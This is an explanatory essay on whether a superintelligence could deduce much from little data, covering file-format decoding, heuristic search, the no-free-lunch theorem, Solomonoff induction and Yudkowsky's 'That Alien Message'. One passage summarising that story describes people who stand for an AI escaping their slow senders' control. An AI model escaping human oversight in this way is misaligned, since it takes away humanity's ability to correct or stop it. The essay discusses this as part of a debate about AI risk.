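# Prior knowledge, heuristics and brute-force search in arguments about superintelligence

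## What "intelligence is not magic" means

A superintelligence is a system that would far outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. How dangerous it could be depends partly on how much it could work out from the information it receives. People who think the dangers are exaggerated often reply that "intelligence is not magic." This is literally true, since a superintelligence would still run on finite hardware and obey the laws of physics, but people disagree about what follows from it.

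In June 2022, a contributor to LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed the risks of AI, wrote that they had stopped believing intelligence to be "magical". Their example was a claim they misremembered from a reading binge in 2017, that a superintelligence could work out the laws of physics from one video frame of a falling apple. They attributed the claim to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and the forum's founder, and now placed it "somewhere between deeply magical and utter nonsense". Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes a weaker claim, that by the third frame the superintelligence is considering general relativity as one hypothesis among others. The contributor added a correction, left the original wording in place because people had already replied to it, and still disagreed, less strongly, with the weaker claim.

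Some readers defended even the misremembered version. A commenter called faul_sname thought the feat "barely superhuman" because a photograph from a modern camera contains a lot of easily decoded information about the world. The commenter argued that a patient programmer could work out the file format, notice that the numbers form a grid, and eventually guess that the grid shows a three-dimensional scene.

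The framing of this subject comes from a reply by anonymousaisafety, collected under *All of anonymousaisafety's Comments + Replies*. The commenter argues that a superintelligence given an unknown file would not try every decoding. It would use heuristics and whatever it knew about the file's origin, look up the features of common image formats on the internet, and check the file against them. If none fitted, it would "throw up metaphorical hands, and concede defeat".

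Few would dispute that a capable system would start with the common formats. It is more doubtful that the system would give up if those failed. It could still do a lot short of trying every possible decoding, such as looking for patterns that repeat at regular intervals, and anonymousaisafety has to assume that this work would not get far.

### Recognising a PNG file

PNG, a common format for pictures on the web, illustrates the terms in this argument. The web standards consortium W3C describes it as lossless and compressed in its *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)*. Because of the compression, the bytes in the file are not simply the colours of successive pixels, and someone who read them as a grid of colour values would see something close to noise.

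A byte is a number from 0 to 255, which a computer stores as eight binary digits. W3C's *PNG (Portable Network Graphics) Specification* (1996) requires every PNG file to begin with the same eight bytes: 137 80 78 71 13 10 26 10. Fixed opening bytes like these are called a file signature, and anyone who knows them can identify the format. MultimediaWiki's *Portable Network Graphics* explains that 80, 78 and 71 are the character codes for the letters P, N and G, while 137 lies outside the range of plain text, which makes a program less likely to mistake the picture for a text file. The pair 13 10 is an old-style line ending. If a program converts the line endings in transit, the pair changes, so the damage can be detected.

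Software that has the signature needs eight comparisons to recognise the file. The published standard describes the rest of the file as a series of chunks, the first of which gives the picture's width and height, and specifies how to undo the compression. Comparing the opening bytes with a list of signatures is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually finds a good answer quickly but doesn't guarantee one. It fails if a file has lost its first eight bytes, and it gives the wrong answer if someone adds those bytes to the front of a different kind of file.

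A reasoner that has never seen the format and resorts to brute-force search tries every possible decoding program in turn, without knowing which are more likely to be correct. These programs make up its hypothesis space, the set of all explanations it could consider, and the search fails because that space is too large.

The size of a search space is easiest to measure in bits. A bit is the information that halves the remaining possibilities when they are equally likely, so 10 bits single out one possibility among 1,024, and the 64 bits of the PNG signature single out one file opening among 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19. There are 2^512 possible programs 64 bytes long (roughly one line of printed text), which is more than 10^154. One participant in the 2022 discussion calculated that if every atom in the universe tested one program per nanosecond for 100 billion years, a brute-force search would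 cover programs of up to about 44 bytes. A PNG decoder is much longer than that because it has to undo the compression.

The informed reasoner escapes the search because of its prior, meaning how likely it holds each hypothesis to be before it sees the data at hand. Suppose it gives only one chance in a million that an unknown file is a PNG. A PNG is certain to begin with the signature, whereas a file of random bytes would do so with probability 1 in 2^64. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of those two probabilities gives about 18 trillion to one in favour of PNG. The prior could have been a thousand times smaller without making any practical difference. (Real files are not random bytes, so the doubt that remains is about forgery or damage more than coincidence.)

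The same eight bytes are almost useless to the reasoner that has never heard of PNG. It can hypothesize that files of this kind begin with these eight numbers, but stating that hypothesis requires spelling the numbers out. That takes 64 bits, exactly as many as the hypothesis saves by predicting them.

This kind of accounting uses description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that reproduces some data. In a hypothetical example from faul_sname, a pressure sensor on the Hubble Space Telescope records one byte per second for two weeks, and every reading is zero. The file holds 1,209,600 bytes, but a program of a few dozen bytes can print it.

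A reasoner with no experience of the world can also set a prior by description length, favouring short programs and halving the weight for each additional bit. If the shortest PNG decoder took 1,000 bytes, such a prior would give it a weight of about 2^-8000. A one-megabyte picture contains eight million bits, so once someone had proposed the right decoder, the regularities it exposed in the picture could easily outweigh the 8,000-bit handicap. But a reasoner that worked through programs in order of length would never reach the decoder, while one that had read the PNG standard could propose it immediately.

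### Computable and efficiently computable

A problem is computable if some program, given unlimited time and memory, is sure to finish with the right answer. It is efficiently computable if a program can do so with time and memory that stay manageable as the problem grows. Theorists usually count a running time as manageable if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, which excludes times that double with every added bit. Trying every decoder of up to 1,000 bytes, each with a time limit, is computable but infeasible. The commenter anonymousaisafety considered this distinction central, arguing that a superintelligence can do only what is efficiently computable. The commenter complained that proposals to "search all possible resolutions" of an image were "hiding high computational costs behind short English descriptions".

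The complaint is sound in general, but resolutions are a poor example of it. An uncompressed picture of 1280 by 720 pixels has 921,600 pixels, and only 117 combinations of width and height multiply to that number. Once the number of bytes per pixel is known, a laptop can try all 117 in a moment and keep the one in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other most. The search gets harder when the layout of each pixel is also unknown, because the number of ways to divide its bits among colours grows very fast, as anonymousaisafety went on to count. Whether brute force is feasible therefore depends on how many candidates the searcher can rule out beforehand and how many remain to be tried.

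At the far end is Solomonoff induction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and updates on the data. No computer can carry it out, because that would require knowing which programs run forever without producing an output. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky used it as the theoretical limit on what anyone could extract from evidence, and argued that even a civilisation of brilliant physicists would fall far short of it. Every real reasoner is a bounded agent, with limited time, memory and computing power, and the essay leaves open how close to the limit such an agent can come.

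This explains some of the misunderstanding in 2022. Another commenter, awenonian, pointed out that Yudkowsky had been arguing about a theoretical limit where computing power is no obstacle, but granted that computing power matters in practice. awenonian also doubted that anonymousaisafety had picked a realistic case. People who want an AI to learn from images give it plain, easy-to-use colour values rather than leaving it to guess among exotic formats.

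### Three questions under one slogan

"Intelligence is not magic" can answer any of three questions, and evidence about one may be irrelevant to the others.

No amount of intelligence can extract an answer that the data don't contain. Yudkowsky argues that a reasoner cannot expect one further bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. As anonymousaisafety pointed out, the string of zeros from the telescope might record one sensor or two redundant ones, in kilopascals or pounds per square inch, and the bytes would be identical in each case. A reasoner could still settle the matter with outside knowledge, for instance from the sensor's data sheet, but then the answer would come from the data sheet. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023),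 by a computational physicist, examines the same problem for the falling apple by asking what a few frames could make probable with no other information.

*Can a feasible computation find it?* Data can determine an answer that nobody can feasibly compute. faul_sname, though optimistic about photographs, agreed that some files could not be decoded, such as about a million zero bytes encrypted with AES-256, a standard cipher. If the key is random, there are some 10^77 keys to try. Anyone who has the right one can recover the zeros in a fraction of a second, and practically every wrong key yields noise, so in the information-theoretic sense the file identifies the right key almost without ambiguity. The file's description length is also tiny, because a short program containing the cipher and the key reproduces all of it. But there is no known practical way to find that program without the key.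 The PNG file is at the easy end of the same scale for someone who has read the standard. The real argument is about the cases in between, where there is structure to notice but no specification to consult.

*How much power would finding it give?* Most of the original 2022 post is about this. It gives the example of an insurer who charges $100,000 for a policy that pays out $1,000,000 if some event happens. An insurer who is 90% sure that the event won't happen expects to break even. At 99%, the expected profit is $90,000 per customer. Going to 99.9% adds $9,000, and going to 99.99% adds $900, so each tenfold reduction in the chance of error adds a tenth as much profit as the one before. The post concludes that better prediction has sharply diminishing returns, except in winner-take-all contests, where a slight edge can decide everything.

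The arithmetic is right, but the example is narrow because it fixes the bet in advance and lets the insurer improve only at that bet. A commenter objected that the human advantage over chimpanzees has a lot to do with asking questions that chimpanzees cannot ask, and little to do with locating bananas more accurately. The author accepted that the calculation covered a single domain and left open whether accuracy in one domain carries over to others.

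No one in these arguments has to believe that intelligence is unlimited. The wiki page *general intelligence* says that general intelligence does not imply the ability to solve every kind of cognitive problem. Expertium's *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* grants that no intelligence can override the laws of physics, but points out that people call feats magical well before that point, sometimes even when another human performs them.

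Those who side with anonymousaisafety hold that a capable system recognises what it already knows and does not search through everything else, so it fails on problems that its knowledge and heuristics don't cover. Those who side with Yudkowsky hold that humans use so little of the information in their evidence that human failures are almost no guide to the limit of what intelligence can do. Others, including Expertium, think this limit matters much less than either camp supposes, because a system could be dangerous while still far below it.

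## The case that a capable system recognises and does not search

The commenter anonymousaisafety supported the claim that a superintelligence would rely on known formats by counting the possibilities it would face without them. Even if a picture is stored in the simplest way, as an uncompressed grid of pixels, someone who doesn't know the format has to work out how many bits each pixel takes up and how those bits divide into channels, the separate numbers that make up a pixel. A colour photograph usually has three channels, for red, green and blue, and may have a fourth for transparency. Some laser scanners record five numbers per point: three coordinates, the range and the intensity.

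### Counting the formats

Suppose each pixel occupies 64 bits. A row of 64 bits has 63 gaps, and dividing it among k channels of at least one bit each means placing k − 1 dividers in different gaps. The number of possible layouts is therefore the binomial coefficient

C(63, k − 1) = 63! / ((k − 1)! × (64 − k)!)

where 63! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 63. Three channels give 1,953 layouts, four give 39,711 and five give 595,665. (With only four bits and three channels there would be three layouts: 2-1-1, 1-2-1 and 1-1-2.) If the number of channels could be anything from 1 to 64, the total would be 2^63, or about 9 × 10^18.

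The figure of 64 bits is a guess, so the count must also cover 63 bits, 62 bits and so on. Odd sizes do occur. A format might give each pixel three bytes of colour and one bit of transparency, either packing the pixels at 25 bits each or collecting the transparency bits of eight pixels into a separate byte. Adding the counts for every size up to 64 bits, with no more than five channels, gives about 8.3 million layouts.

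Other choices multiply this number. Many files open with a header, which in a bitmap can take up 26 to 138 bytes, and the number of pixels after it determines which widths are possible. With 117 widths, as for the 1280 by 720 picture, and 139 header lengths from zero to 138 bytes, there are roughly 135 billion ways to read one file. This count excludes byte order (whether a number longer than one byte begins with its most or least significant byte), the order of the colours, and any checksum at the end.

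anonymousaisafety summarised the cost as K × N log N. Here N is the size of the file, log N is roughly how many widths there are to test, and K is the number of layouts. Plenty of useful algorithms take N log N steps, so the trouble comes from K, and the commenter described having no priors as having to pay for all of K. Someone with priors tries the likely layouts first and usually finishes early. That improves the average running time but leaves the worst case as bad as before.

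### Why a smooth picture proves little

Trying a layout is useful only if the system can tell whether it worked. One participant in the 2022 discussion had suggested checking for smoothness, the same resemblance between neighbouring pixels that identifies the right width among the 117. anonymousaisafety replied that the smoothest decoding need not be the true one. For example, a picture and its mirror image have the same smoothness score.

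The commenter also made a more general pigeonhole argument. A picture of 1280 by 720 pixels at three bytes each takes up 2,764,800 bytes, so there are 2^22,118,400 possible pictures of that size. If a computer stores the smoothness score as an eight-byte number, there are at most 2^64 scores. Vast numbers of pictures must therefore share a score, and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

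The meaning of data may stay unknown even when its structure is clear, as with the zeros from the telescope. In anonymousaisafety's example of a megabyte of telemetry, an analyst notices a four-byte field that recurs every 20 bytes and whose value changes slowly, but the field could be a raw reading from a sensor whose calibration table is not in the data.

Camera RAW files pose a similar problem. They hold data more or less as it comes off the sensor, in formats that manufacturers often leave undocumented and sometimes partly encrypt. In a common sensor design, each cell records only one colour, in a repeating pattern of red, green, blue and green, and software has to fill in the missing colours. anonymousaisafety thought that a random RAW format "might as well be impossible" for someone without the camera or any software that handles its files.

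### How engineers decode unknown formats

Engineers do decode such formats, but rarely from a single file. To learn a camera's RAW format, they photograph a white wall, a red wall and a checkerboard, and look in the files for the patterns they already know must be there. To decode a saved video game, they enter a particular name or date, save, change one entry, save again and compare the two files. If nearly the whole file changes, it is probably encrypted, or the game has copied its memory to disk in no fixed order.

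The engineers also alter bytes and load the edited file back into the program. An error message about an invalid length suggests that they have changed a length field, and one about negative time suggests a timestamp. If the program rejects every change, encryption is again a likely explanation. Even so, the engineers may learn that a certain byte has to be 203 without ever finding out why.

This supports the case for prior knowledge in two ways. The engineers start with expectations about what the data should look like, and they can run experiments, which someone with a single file cannot. In principle, 23 well-chosen yes-or-no answers could single out one of the 8.3 million layouts, whereas more passive data may keep fitting several hypotheses equally well. anonymousaisafety allowed that many examples of one format can reveal length fields that would not be apparent from a single file,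 and that a sender who wants a stranger to decode a message can make that possible with very few shared assumptions. The disagreement was over files that nobody had designed for strangers to decode, and the participants proposed decoding contests to settle it.

### What the count leaves out

No engineer would choose most of the layouts in the count. awenonian's example was a 61-bit pixel with 2 bits for red, 54 for green and 5 for blue. If a picture instead has up to five channels, all of the same size, with eight common sizes and two byte orders to choose from, there are 80 possible layouts. Combining these with the 117 widths and 139 header lengths gives about 1.3 million candidates, which a laptop could score on a small sample of pixels in minutes. A system could try these first and move on to the odd layouts only if they all fail.

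awenonian was less confident than this arithmetic suggests. The 200 most common passwords cover only a little over 4% of those in use, so the 1,000 likeliest formats might also miss most of the probability. Passwords are probably a poor comparison, though. People are supposed to choose passwords that others can't guess, while the designer of a format usually wants other programs to read it.

More seriously, the count multiplies choices that a decoder can often make one at a time. In a photograph, the highest bit of a colour value seldom changes from one pixel to the next, while the lowest bit is close to random. Someone who suspects 64-bit pixels can measure how often each of the 64 bit positions changes between neighbouring pixels. If the highest bits come first, the rate rises through each channel and drops where the next one begins. The drops reveal the channel boundaries after 64 measurements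 instead of up to 2^63 trials. As faul_sname pointed out, the decoder can find the image's width separately, because each row nearly repeats the one before it.

The shortcut depends on being able to see when a guess is partly right. In an uncompressed picture, a decoder that has the pixel size right and the width wrong still produces streaks that hint at the width. Compression removes most of the repetition behind these clues, and a decompressor with one wrong rule tends to produce garbage that doesn't show which rule is wrong. Encryption is designed to leave no such clues. The counting argument is therefore weak for the plain grids anonymousaisafety applied it to, but the broader claim about prior knowledge is much stronger for compressed files like PNGs.

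The pigeonhole argument has a different gap. It counts all the pictures that a file of that size could hold, but the decoder has only one file. That file has 135 billion readings and there are 1.8 × 10^19 possible scores, so no two readings need have the same score. Some do because of symmetry, such as mirror images, but confusing these often does little harm, since an apple falls the same way in both. Confusing red and blue is worse for anyone who needs to know the wavelengths.

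Smoothness is still a bad criterion by itself, because a "decoder" that ignores the file and prints a grey rectangle gets a perfect score. Description length avoids this by counting both the decoder and whatever else is needed to rebuild the file exactly. The grey rectangle then saves nothing, because the entire file is still needed. A decoder that turned the bytes of an apple photograph into an equally smooth picture of a boat would have to contain most of the boat picture, which might take millions of bits, so it could be far longer than a decoder that produced the apple.

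### Heuristic search and the knowledge principle

The idea that intelligence replaces search with knowledge is much older than the 2022 discussion. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, made it central to their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They held that intelligent systems solve problems by heuristic search, generating possible solutions and modifying them step by step until one passes a test. A problem therefore needs both a test and a generator. Chess has a perfect test for victory, checkmate, but nobody has a generator that simply produces a winning strategy.

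Newell and Simon's simplest example was the equation AX + B = CX + D. A program could try one number after another for X and check each. It could also subtract CX from both sides, subtract B, and divide by A − C, which reaches the answer without a wrong step. The second method uses knowledge of which operations leave the solution unchanged, and chooses among them by comparing the equation with the form "X = something". They saw this as moving part of the test into the generator, so that the program never produces most of the wrong candidates.

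Newell and Simon also drew evidence from human chess players. Chess programs of the time examined up to a million branches, while grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred. Newell and Simon attributed much of a master's skill to recognising about 50,000 patterns on the board. They argued that a system goes almost directly to its goal when it knows enough, but faces a rapidly growing number of possibilities when its knowledge runs out. They also thought brute-force chess was an unpromising line of research, although Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" later cited chess as a victory for massive search.

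This is close to anonymousaisafety's picture, but Newell and Simon did not divide problem solving into recognition and brute force. Suppose two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and someone wants to know whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the remaining 62. They could try every arrangement. But the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other, and the covering is impossible because each domino covers one of each. A solver who had never seen the puzzle could find this argument without trying every arrangement, by describing the board as a number of squares of each colour. Newell and Simon conceded, however, that finding a good description might itself take a search, of a kind that researchers barely understood.

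In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum proposed the knowledge principle, that a system performs a complex task well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". They counted concepts, methods, models and heuristics as knowledge, as well as facts. They argued that knowledge preserves the results of earlier searches, which take a lot of work to repeat, and that only a small part of it can be generalised across subjects without losing most of its power.

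Their main exhibit was Dendral, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory data. For a compound with the formula C20H43N, Lenat and Feigenbaum listed how many structures remained as the program gained each source of knowledge:

| Source of knowledge | Structures remaining |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom forms | 14,715,814 |
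| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting NMR data | 1 |

The whole reduction is about 25 bits, and the last row accounts for 20 of them. The rules in that row require data from NMR (nuclear magnetic resonance), which measures how atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field. The table therefore doesn't separate the contribution of expert knowledge to Dendral's performance from that of extra data. General principles contributed little once the more specific rules were in place, since basic chemistry removed only about a sixth of the remaining candidates.

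Lenat and Feigenbaum also described how the expert systems of the 1980s, programs built from hundreds of if-then rules, worked well inside their specialty and failed abruptly outside it. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose an old car with reddish spots with measles. People fail more gradually. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on general knowledge of electronics, compare the current to water in a pipe, or try switching the circuit off and on again.

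The two authors therefore added a breadth hypothesis, that coping with unexpected situations requires increasingly general knowledge and analogies with distant subjects. They admitted that they had less evidence for it than for the knowledge principle. If the breadth hypothesis is right, a narrow expert system would give up when the usual formats fail, while a superintelligence with broad knowledge would still have many other approaches to try.

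### Hanson's case for content over architecture

The economist Robin Hanson applied a similar view to superintelligence in a long debate with Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange, which began in 2008. They argued about whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. The answer depended partly on whether a few deep insights into how to think could substitute for an enormous amount of accumulated detail.

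In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary after a live debate in 2011, Hanson predicted that the abilities of future superintelligences would "come mainly from vast mental content and computational resources", and that general improvements in architecture would add only a little. He pointed to research which found that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. He also cited Lenat, who had concluded from an earlier program, Eurisko, that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. Elsewhere in the debate, Hanson compared minds to cities, arguing that nobody expects a sudden theoretical insight to produce a city vastly better than New York, because cities work well by getting many details right.

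Lenat had acted on his conclusion by starting Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson admired the project, but Yudkowsky replied that almost all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He proposed replacing every English word in a system with a random label to see what the system could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play as well as before, but Cyc could do little beyond some simple mathematics. Hanson objected that relabelling would also destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation, which is a fair criticism of the test. Yudkowsky argued more broadly that stored statements are useless without the largely invisible mental machinery that connects them to the world.

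About fifteen years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared the two men's predictions with what had happened. It judged Yudkowsky clearly right about Cyc, since modern language models had far surpassed it without importing its database. Hanson did better on the importance of computing power and on whether AI systems could share what they had learned. Overall, the comparison slightly favoured Hanson.

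The result on prior knowledge is mixed. Language models contain a vast amount of content, as Hanson expected, but they acquired it through a general learning method rather than through hand-coding. Yudkowsky agreed that a capable mind avoids blind search. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he defined an insight as knowledge about the structure of a search space, which lets a mind skip most of the space. He and Hanson disagreed mainly about how much such knowledge remained to be found and whether one AI could find it quickly.

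### The no-free-lunch theorem

A mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem, sets a minimum on the prior knowledge a reasoner needs. Each input in a finite set has a label of 0 or 1, and a learner sees some of the labels and guesses the others. If every assignment of labels is equally likely, every learning method has an expected error of exactly one half on the unseen inputs. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version of the theorem for this uniform distribution and notes that David Wolpert's better-known theorem generalises it.

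An example with three pixels shows why. If each pixel is black or white, there are eight possible pictures, and the learner has to guess the third pixel after seeing the first two. If the first two are black, the third is equally likely to be black or white. A learner that copies the neighbouring pixel gets one of these two pictures right, and a learner that always chooses the opposite colour gets the other right. The same is true for the other three combinations of the first two pixels, so each learner is right for four of the eight pictures, and a superintelligence would do no better than random guessing.

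The proof is the same with more inputs. However many labels the learner has seen, the assignments that agree with them split evenly on every unseen input. Newell and Simon had similarly observed that if solutions are scattered at random, no system can show more intelligence than another in searching for them, though one might be luckier.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* reports that people often use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that general-purpose learning is impossible and that researchers should concentrate on specific domains. The argument fails because the theorem assumes that every possible labelling of the data is equally likely, which is a very strong assumption. It makes the labels a learner has seen irrelevant to the ones it hasn't. Such a world would have no regularities to learn, so concentrating on a specific domain wouldn't help either.

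A weak assumption is enough to escape the theorem's result. Suppose each pixel in a black-and-white picture has a 90% chance of matching the one before it. The learner that copies its neighbour is now right nine times out of ten, and its rival only one time in ten. If the picture has 921,600 pixels, this assumption alone allows a compressor to shorten the file to about 432,000 bits on average, less than half its original size. The assumption contains nothing about apples, cameras or file formats. The theorem shows that a learner needs some prior, but the prior can be as broad as expecting that nearby things tend to be alike, or giving short descriptions more weight than long ones.

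Whether such a prior suits the real world is an empirical question. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) points out that almost no data drawn from a uniform distribution can be compressed significantly. (Simple counting shows that fewer than one file in 1,000 can be shortened by more than 10 bits.) Real datasets are highly compressible, and the paper finds that neural networks have a matching preference for simple patterns. Even untrained GPT models with random settings share this preference. Convolutional networks, though designed for images, have biases that are also useful for tabular data.

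Training can add further priors that are also fairly general. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, for example, engineers can adapt a language model to handle images without enormous difficulty, and they routinely reuse what a network learned on one task for several others. This counts against Lenat and Feigenbaum's estimate that only a small part of knowledge remains powerful when applied to another subject, although it doesn't show how widely such knowledge can be applied.

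A broad prior, such as a preference for short programs, does not supply a good way to generate candidates, so it could not lead a reasoner to the 1,000-byte PNG decoder. Learned knowledge can shrink the search without containing the answer. Human engineers tend to build new formats from familiar parts, such as length fields, checksums and a handful of compression methods. Suppose a decoder for an unknown format amounts to ten choices, each among 1,000 parts that the system already knows. Specifying it then takes about 100 bits instead of 8,000. That is still far too many for blind search, so the system would need clues that let it check some of the choices separately. If the format's designers had shared none of those habits, the system would again have to specify most of the 8,000 bits.

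## The case that humans use only a fraction of their evidence

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky imagines data sent from a universe with different laws of physics. The senders share even less with their readers than the designers of an unfamiliar file format would. He uses the story to argue that clever humans could still work out a great deal from the data, and that an ideal reasoner could work out far more.

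### The flickering stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on today's scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one every 1.005 seconds, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. The stars lie at very different distances, yet the changes reach Earth in a regular sequence, so someone seems to have timed them for Earth. People read each change as a binary digit.

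Structure appears within two minutes. The second group of 32 bits differs from the first in only seven places, and the third differs from the second in nine. Two random groups would match as closely as the first two only about once in a thousand times, so the message can't have been efficiently compressed. Each group also seems to consist of four 8-bit numbers. After about four and a half hours, at the 16,385th bit, the sequence starts to roughly repeat, which suggests a grid with 512 groups per row.

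The stars stop flickering after about seven weeks, having sent 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or only half a megabyte of data. After years of work, two theories survive. One is that the grid is a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, three of whose dimensions behave differently from the other two. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Complicated models can fit the whole grid, but nobody trusts them because they may have been tailored to the data. So the researchers show only the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the rest, and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

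A second grid arrives ten years later. Its first 128 bits show that the automaton theories are wrong and that the five-dimensional objects have moved slightly. Physicists can now propose equations of motion, though these leave a lot open. The third grid, after another ten years, forces a major revision, because two snapshots give an object's velocity but it takes a third to show whether the velocity is changing. By then the civilisation has received 12.6 million bits, or about 1.6 megabytes, and has a good outline of another universe's mechanics. The fourth grid adds little, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as expected.

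Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein fell "a million light-years" short of using his sensory data efficiently. He writes that a Bayesian superintelligence (one that updates its probabilities correctly on the evidence) with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by "the third frame of a falling apple". Relativity might rank below Newtonian mechanics, but it would be "under direct consideration". The third frame matters, like the third grid, because it is the first that can show acceleration. Yudkowsky thought that human civilisation would also come up with relativity if it had ten years to study each frame.

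The story's author decided what the physicists would find, so their success is not evidence that half a megabyte would be enough. Their success also depends on an enormous amount of thinking time. By the time the people in the story escape the senders' control, half a billion years have passed for them and three days for the senders. The story uses the people to represent an AI and the slow-witted senders to represent humanity.

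Several early commenters objected more specifically that the people in the story could compare the grids to the physics and mathematics of their own world, while a mind that had only ever seen the grids would have had much less to build on. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this, arguing that mathematicians who had never seen a three-dimensional scene projected onto a flat surface would still have invented vector spaces and projections. He also pointed out that Riemann developed his geometries before Einstein needed them. This example shows that mathematics can get ahead of physics, but Riemann was generalising from the geometry of familiar surfaces and spaces, so it's weaker evidence about a mind with no such background.

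### The limit on what a bit can teach

Yudkowsky was replying to people who told him there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agreed, but thought they had no idea how high the limit was.

To derive the limit, suppose that every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 hold a share q of the total probability. With probability q, the bit is a 1 and eliminates the hypotheses that predicted a 0, which hold 1 − q. With probability 1 − q, it is a 0 and eliminates those that predicted a 1, which hold q. The expected loss is therefore 2q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half, where it equals one half. If the reasoner is already 90% sure of the next bit, the expected loss is only 18%. This is why a reasoner learns no more from a redundant message than from its compressed version.

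An ideal reasoner, halving the remaining hypotheses with each bit of evidence, could isolate one hypothesis among a billion equally likely ones with 30 bits. A reasoner that eliminated only a quarter of them with each bit would need about 72. An inefficient reasoner can therefore still reach the answer, but it needs more evidence. In Yudkowsky's view, this happened with gravity. People had watched things fall for thousands of years before anyone wrote down the law.

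He gave no estimate of the fraction that humans use, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure it. But people are probably not limited by the raw number of bits. Even if 99% of the first grid were redundant, the remaining 42,000 bits could in principle single out one hypothesis among 2^42,000.

Yudkowsky doubted that any mind, even a Bayesian superintelligence, would ever come remotely close to using its sensory information efficiently. He didn't trust himself to set limits on such minds, but he would have bet on this, though not at very extreme odds. His argument is therefore about how far humans are from the limit, and a superintelligence could far surpass humans without coming near it.

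A commenter named Pearson asked for a proof of concept, such as giving a limited version of an ideal reasoner a picture of a bent blade of grass, or three frames of a falling ball, and seeing whether it produced anything like modern physics. Yudkowsky replied that any AI capable of passing the test would already be dangerous to run. That may be a good reason for caution with a very capable system, but it left Yudkowsky's claim untested. Pearson pointed out that a weak program would also be informative, since it would show how far the method gets with modest resources.

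### Solomonoff induction

The ideal reasoner Yudkowsky had in mind uses Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It requires a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program. For a string of observed bits x, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defines the universal probability as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum covers every program p that makes U print an output beginning with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. (To avoid counting the same program repeatedly, the sum leaves out versions with useless bits added to the end.) M(x) is also the probability that U would print x if someone chose its program by flipping a coin for each bit. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1.

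Suppose that only three programs reproduce the data so far, with lengths of 10, 11 and 13 bits. Their weights are 1/1,024, 1/2,048 and 1/8,192, or a ratio of 8 to 4 to 1. If the first and third programs predict a 1 and the second predicts a 0, the probability of a 1 is 9/13, or about 69%. If a 0 appears, it rules out the first and third programs, and the second then has all the weight.

The same weighting works for hypotheses that give probabilities rather than definite predictions. If hypothesis B takes 100 more bits to write down than hypothesis A, it starts with 2^−100 times the weight. To reach equal weight, B has to give the observed data 2^100 times as much probability as A does, which is a 100-bit advantage in prediction.

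How long this takes depends on how much better B is. Suppose A treats every bit as a coin toss:

- If B predicts every bit with certainty and is always right, it gains one bit each time and draws level after 100 bits. After 110 bits it leads by 1,024 to 1.
- If B gives its predictions a probability of 75% and is right 75% of the time, it gains about 0.19 bits each time and needs about 530.
- If B's predictions are only 51% reliable, and it allows for this, it needs about 350,000.

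Even the last of these is only about a twelfth of the first grid in Yudkowsky's story, so large amounts of data can overcome penalties that look overwhelming at first. But if B predicts the data only as well as A does, it never catches up. General relativity is in this position relative to Newtonian mechanics until the observations include something that Newton's laws predict less well. Whether a few frames of an apple would include such an observation is a question for physics.

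Solomonoff induction includes every computable hypothesis from the start, so a computable version of general relativity would be among its hypotheses before the first frame. Yudkowsky's claim about the apple is therefore interesting only for a bounded agent, which has to think of relativity before it can assign it a probability.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Suppose Solomonoff induction is used to predict the output of a deterministic program whose shortest version is K bits long. At each step, the method gives some probability to the wrong next bit. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, these probabilities add up to at most K × ln 2, or about 0.69K, even if the sequence continues forever. For the 1,000-byte PNG decoder, K would be 8,000 and the total at most about 5,545. The predictions must therefore eventually become almost perfect. If the source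 involves chance, the method's probabilities converge on the true ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) attributes a version of this result to a theorem Solomonoff proved in 1978.

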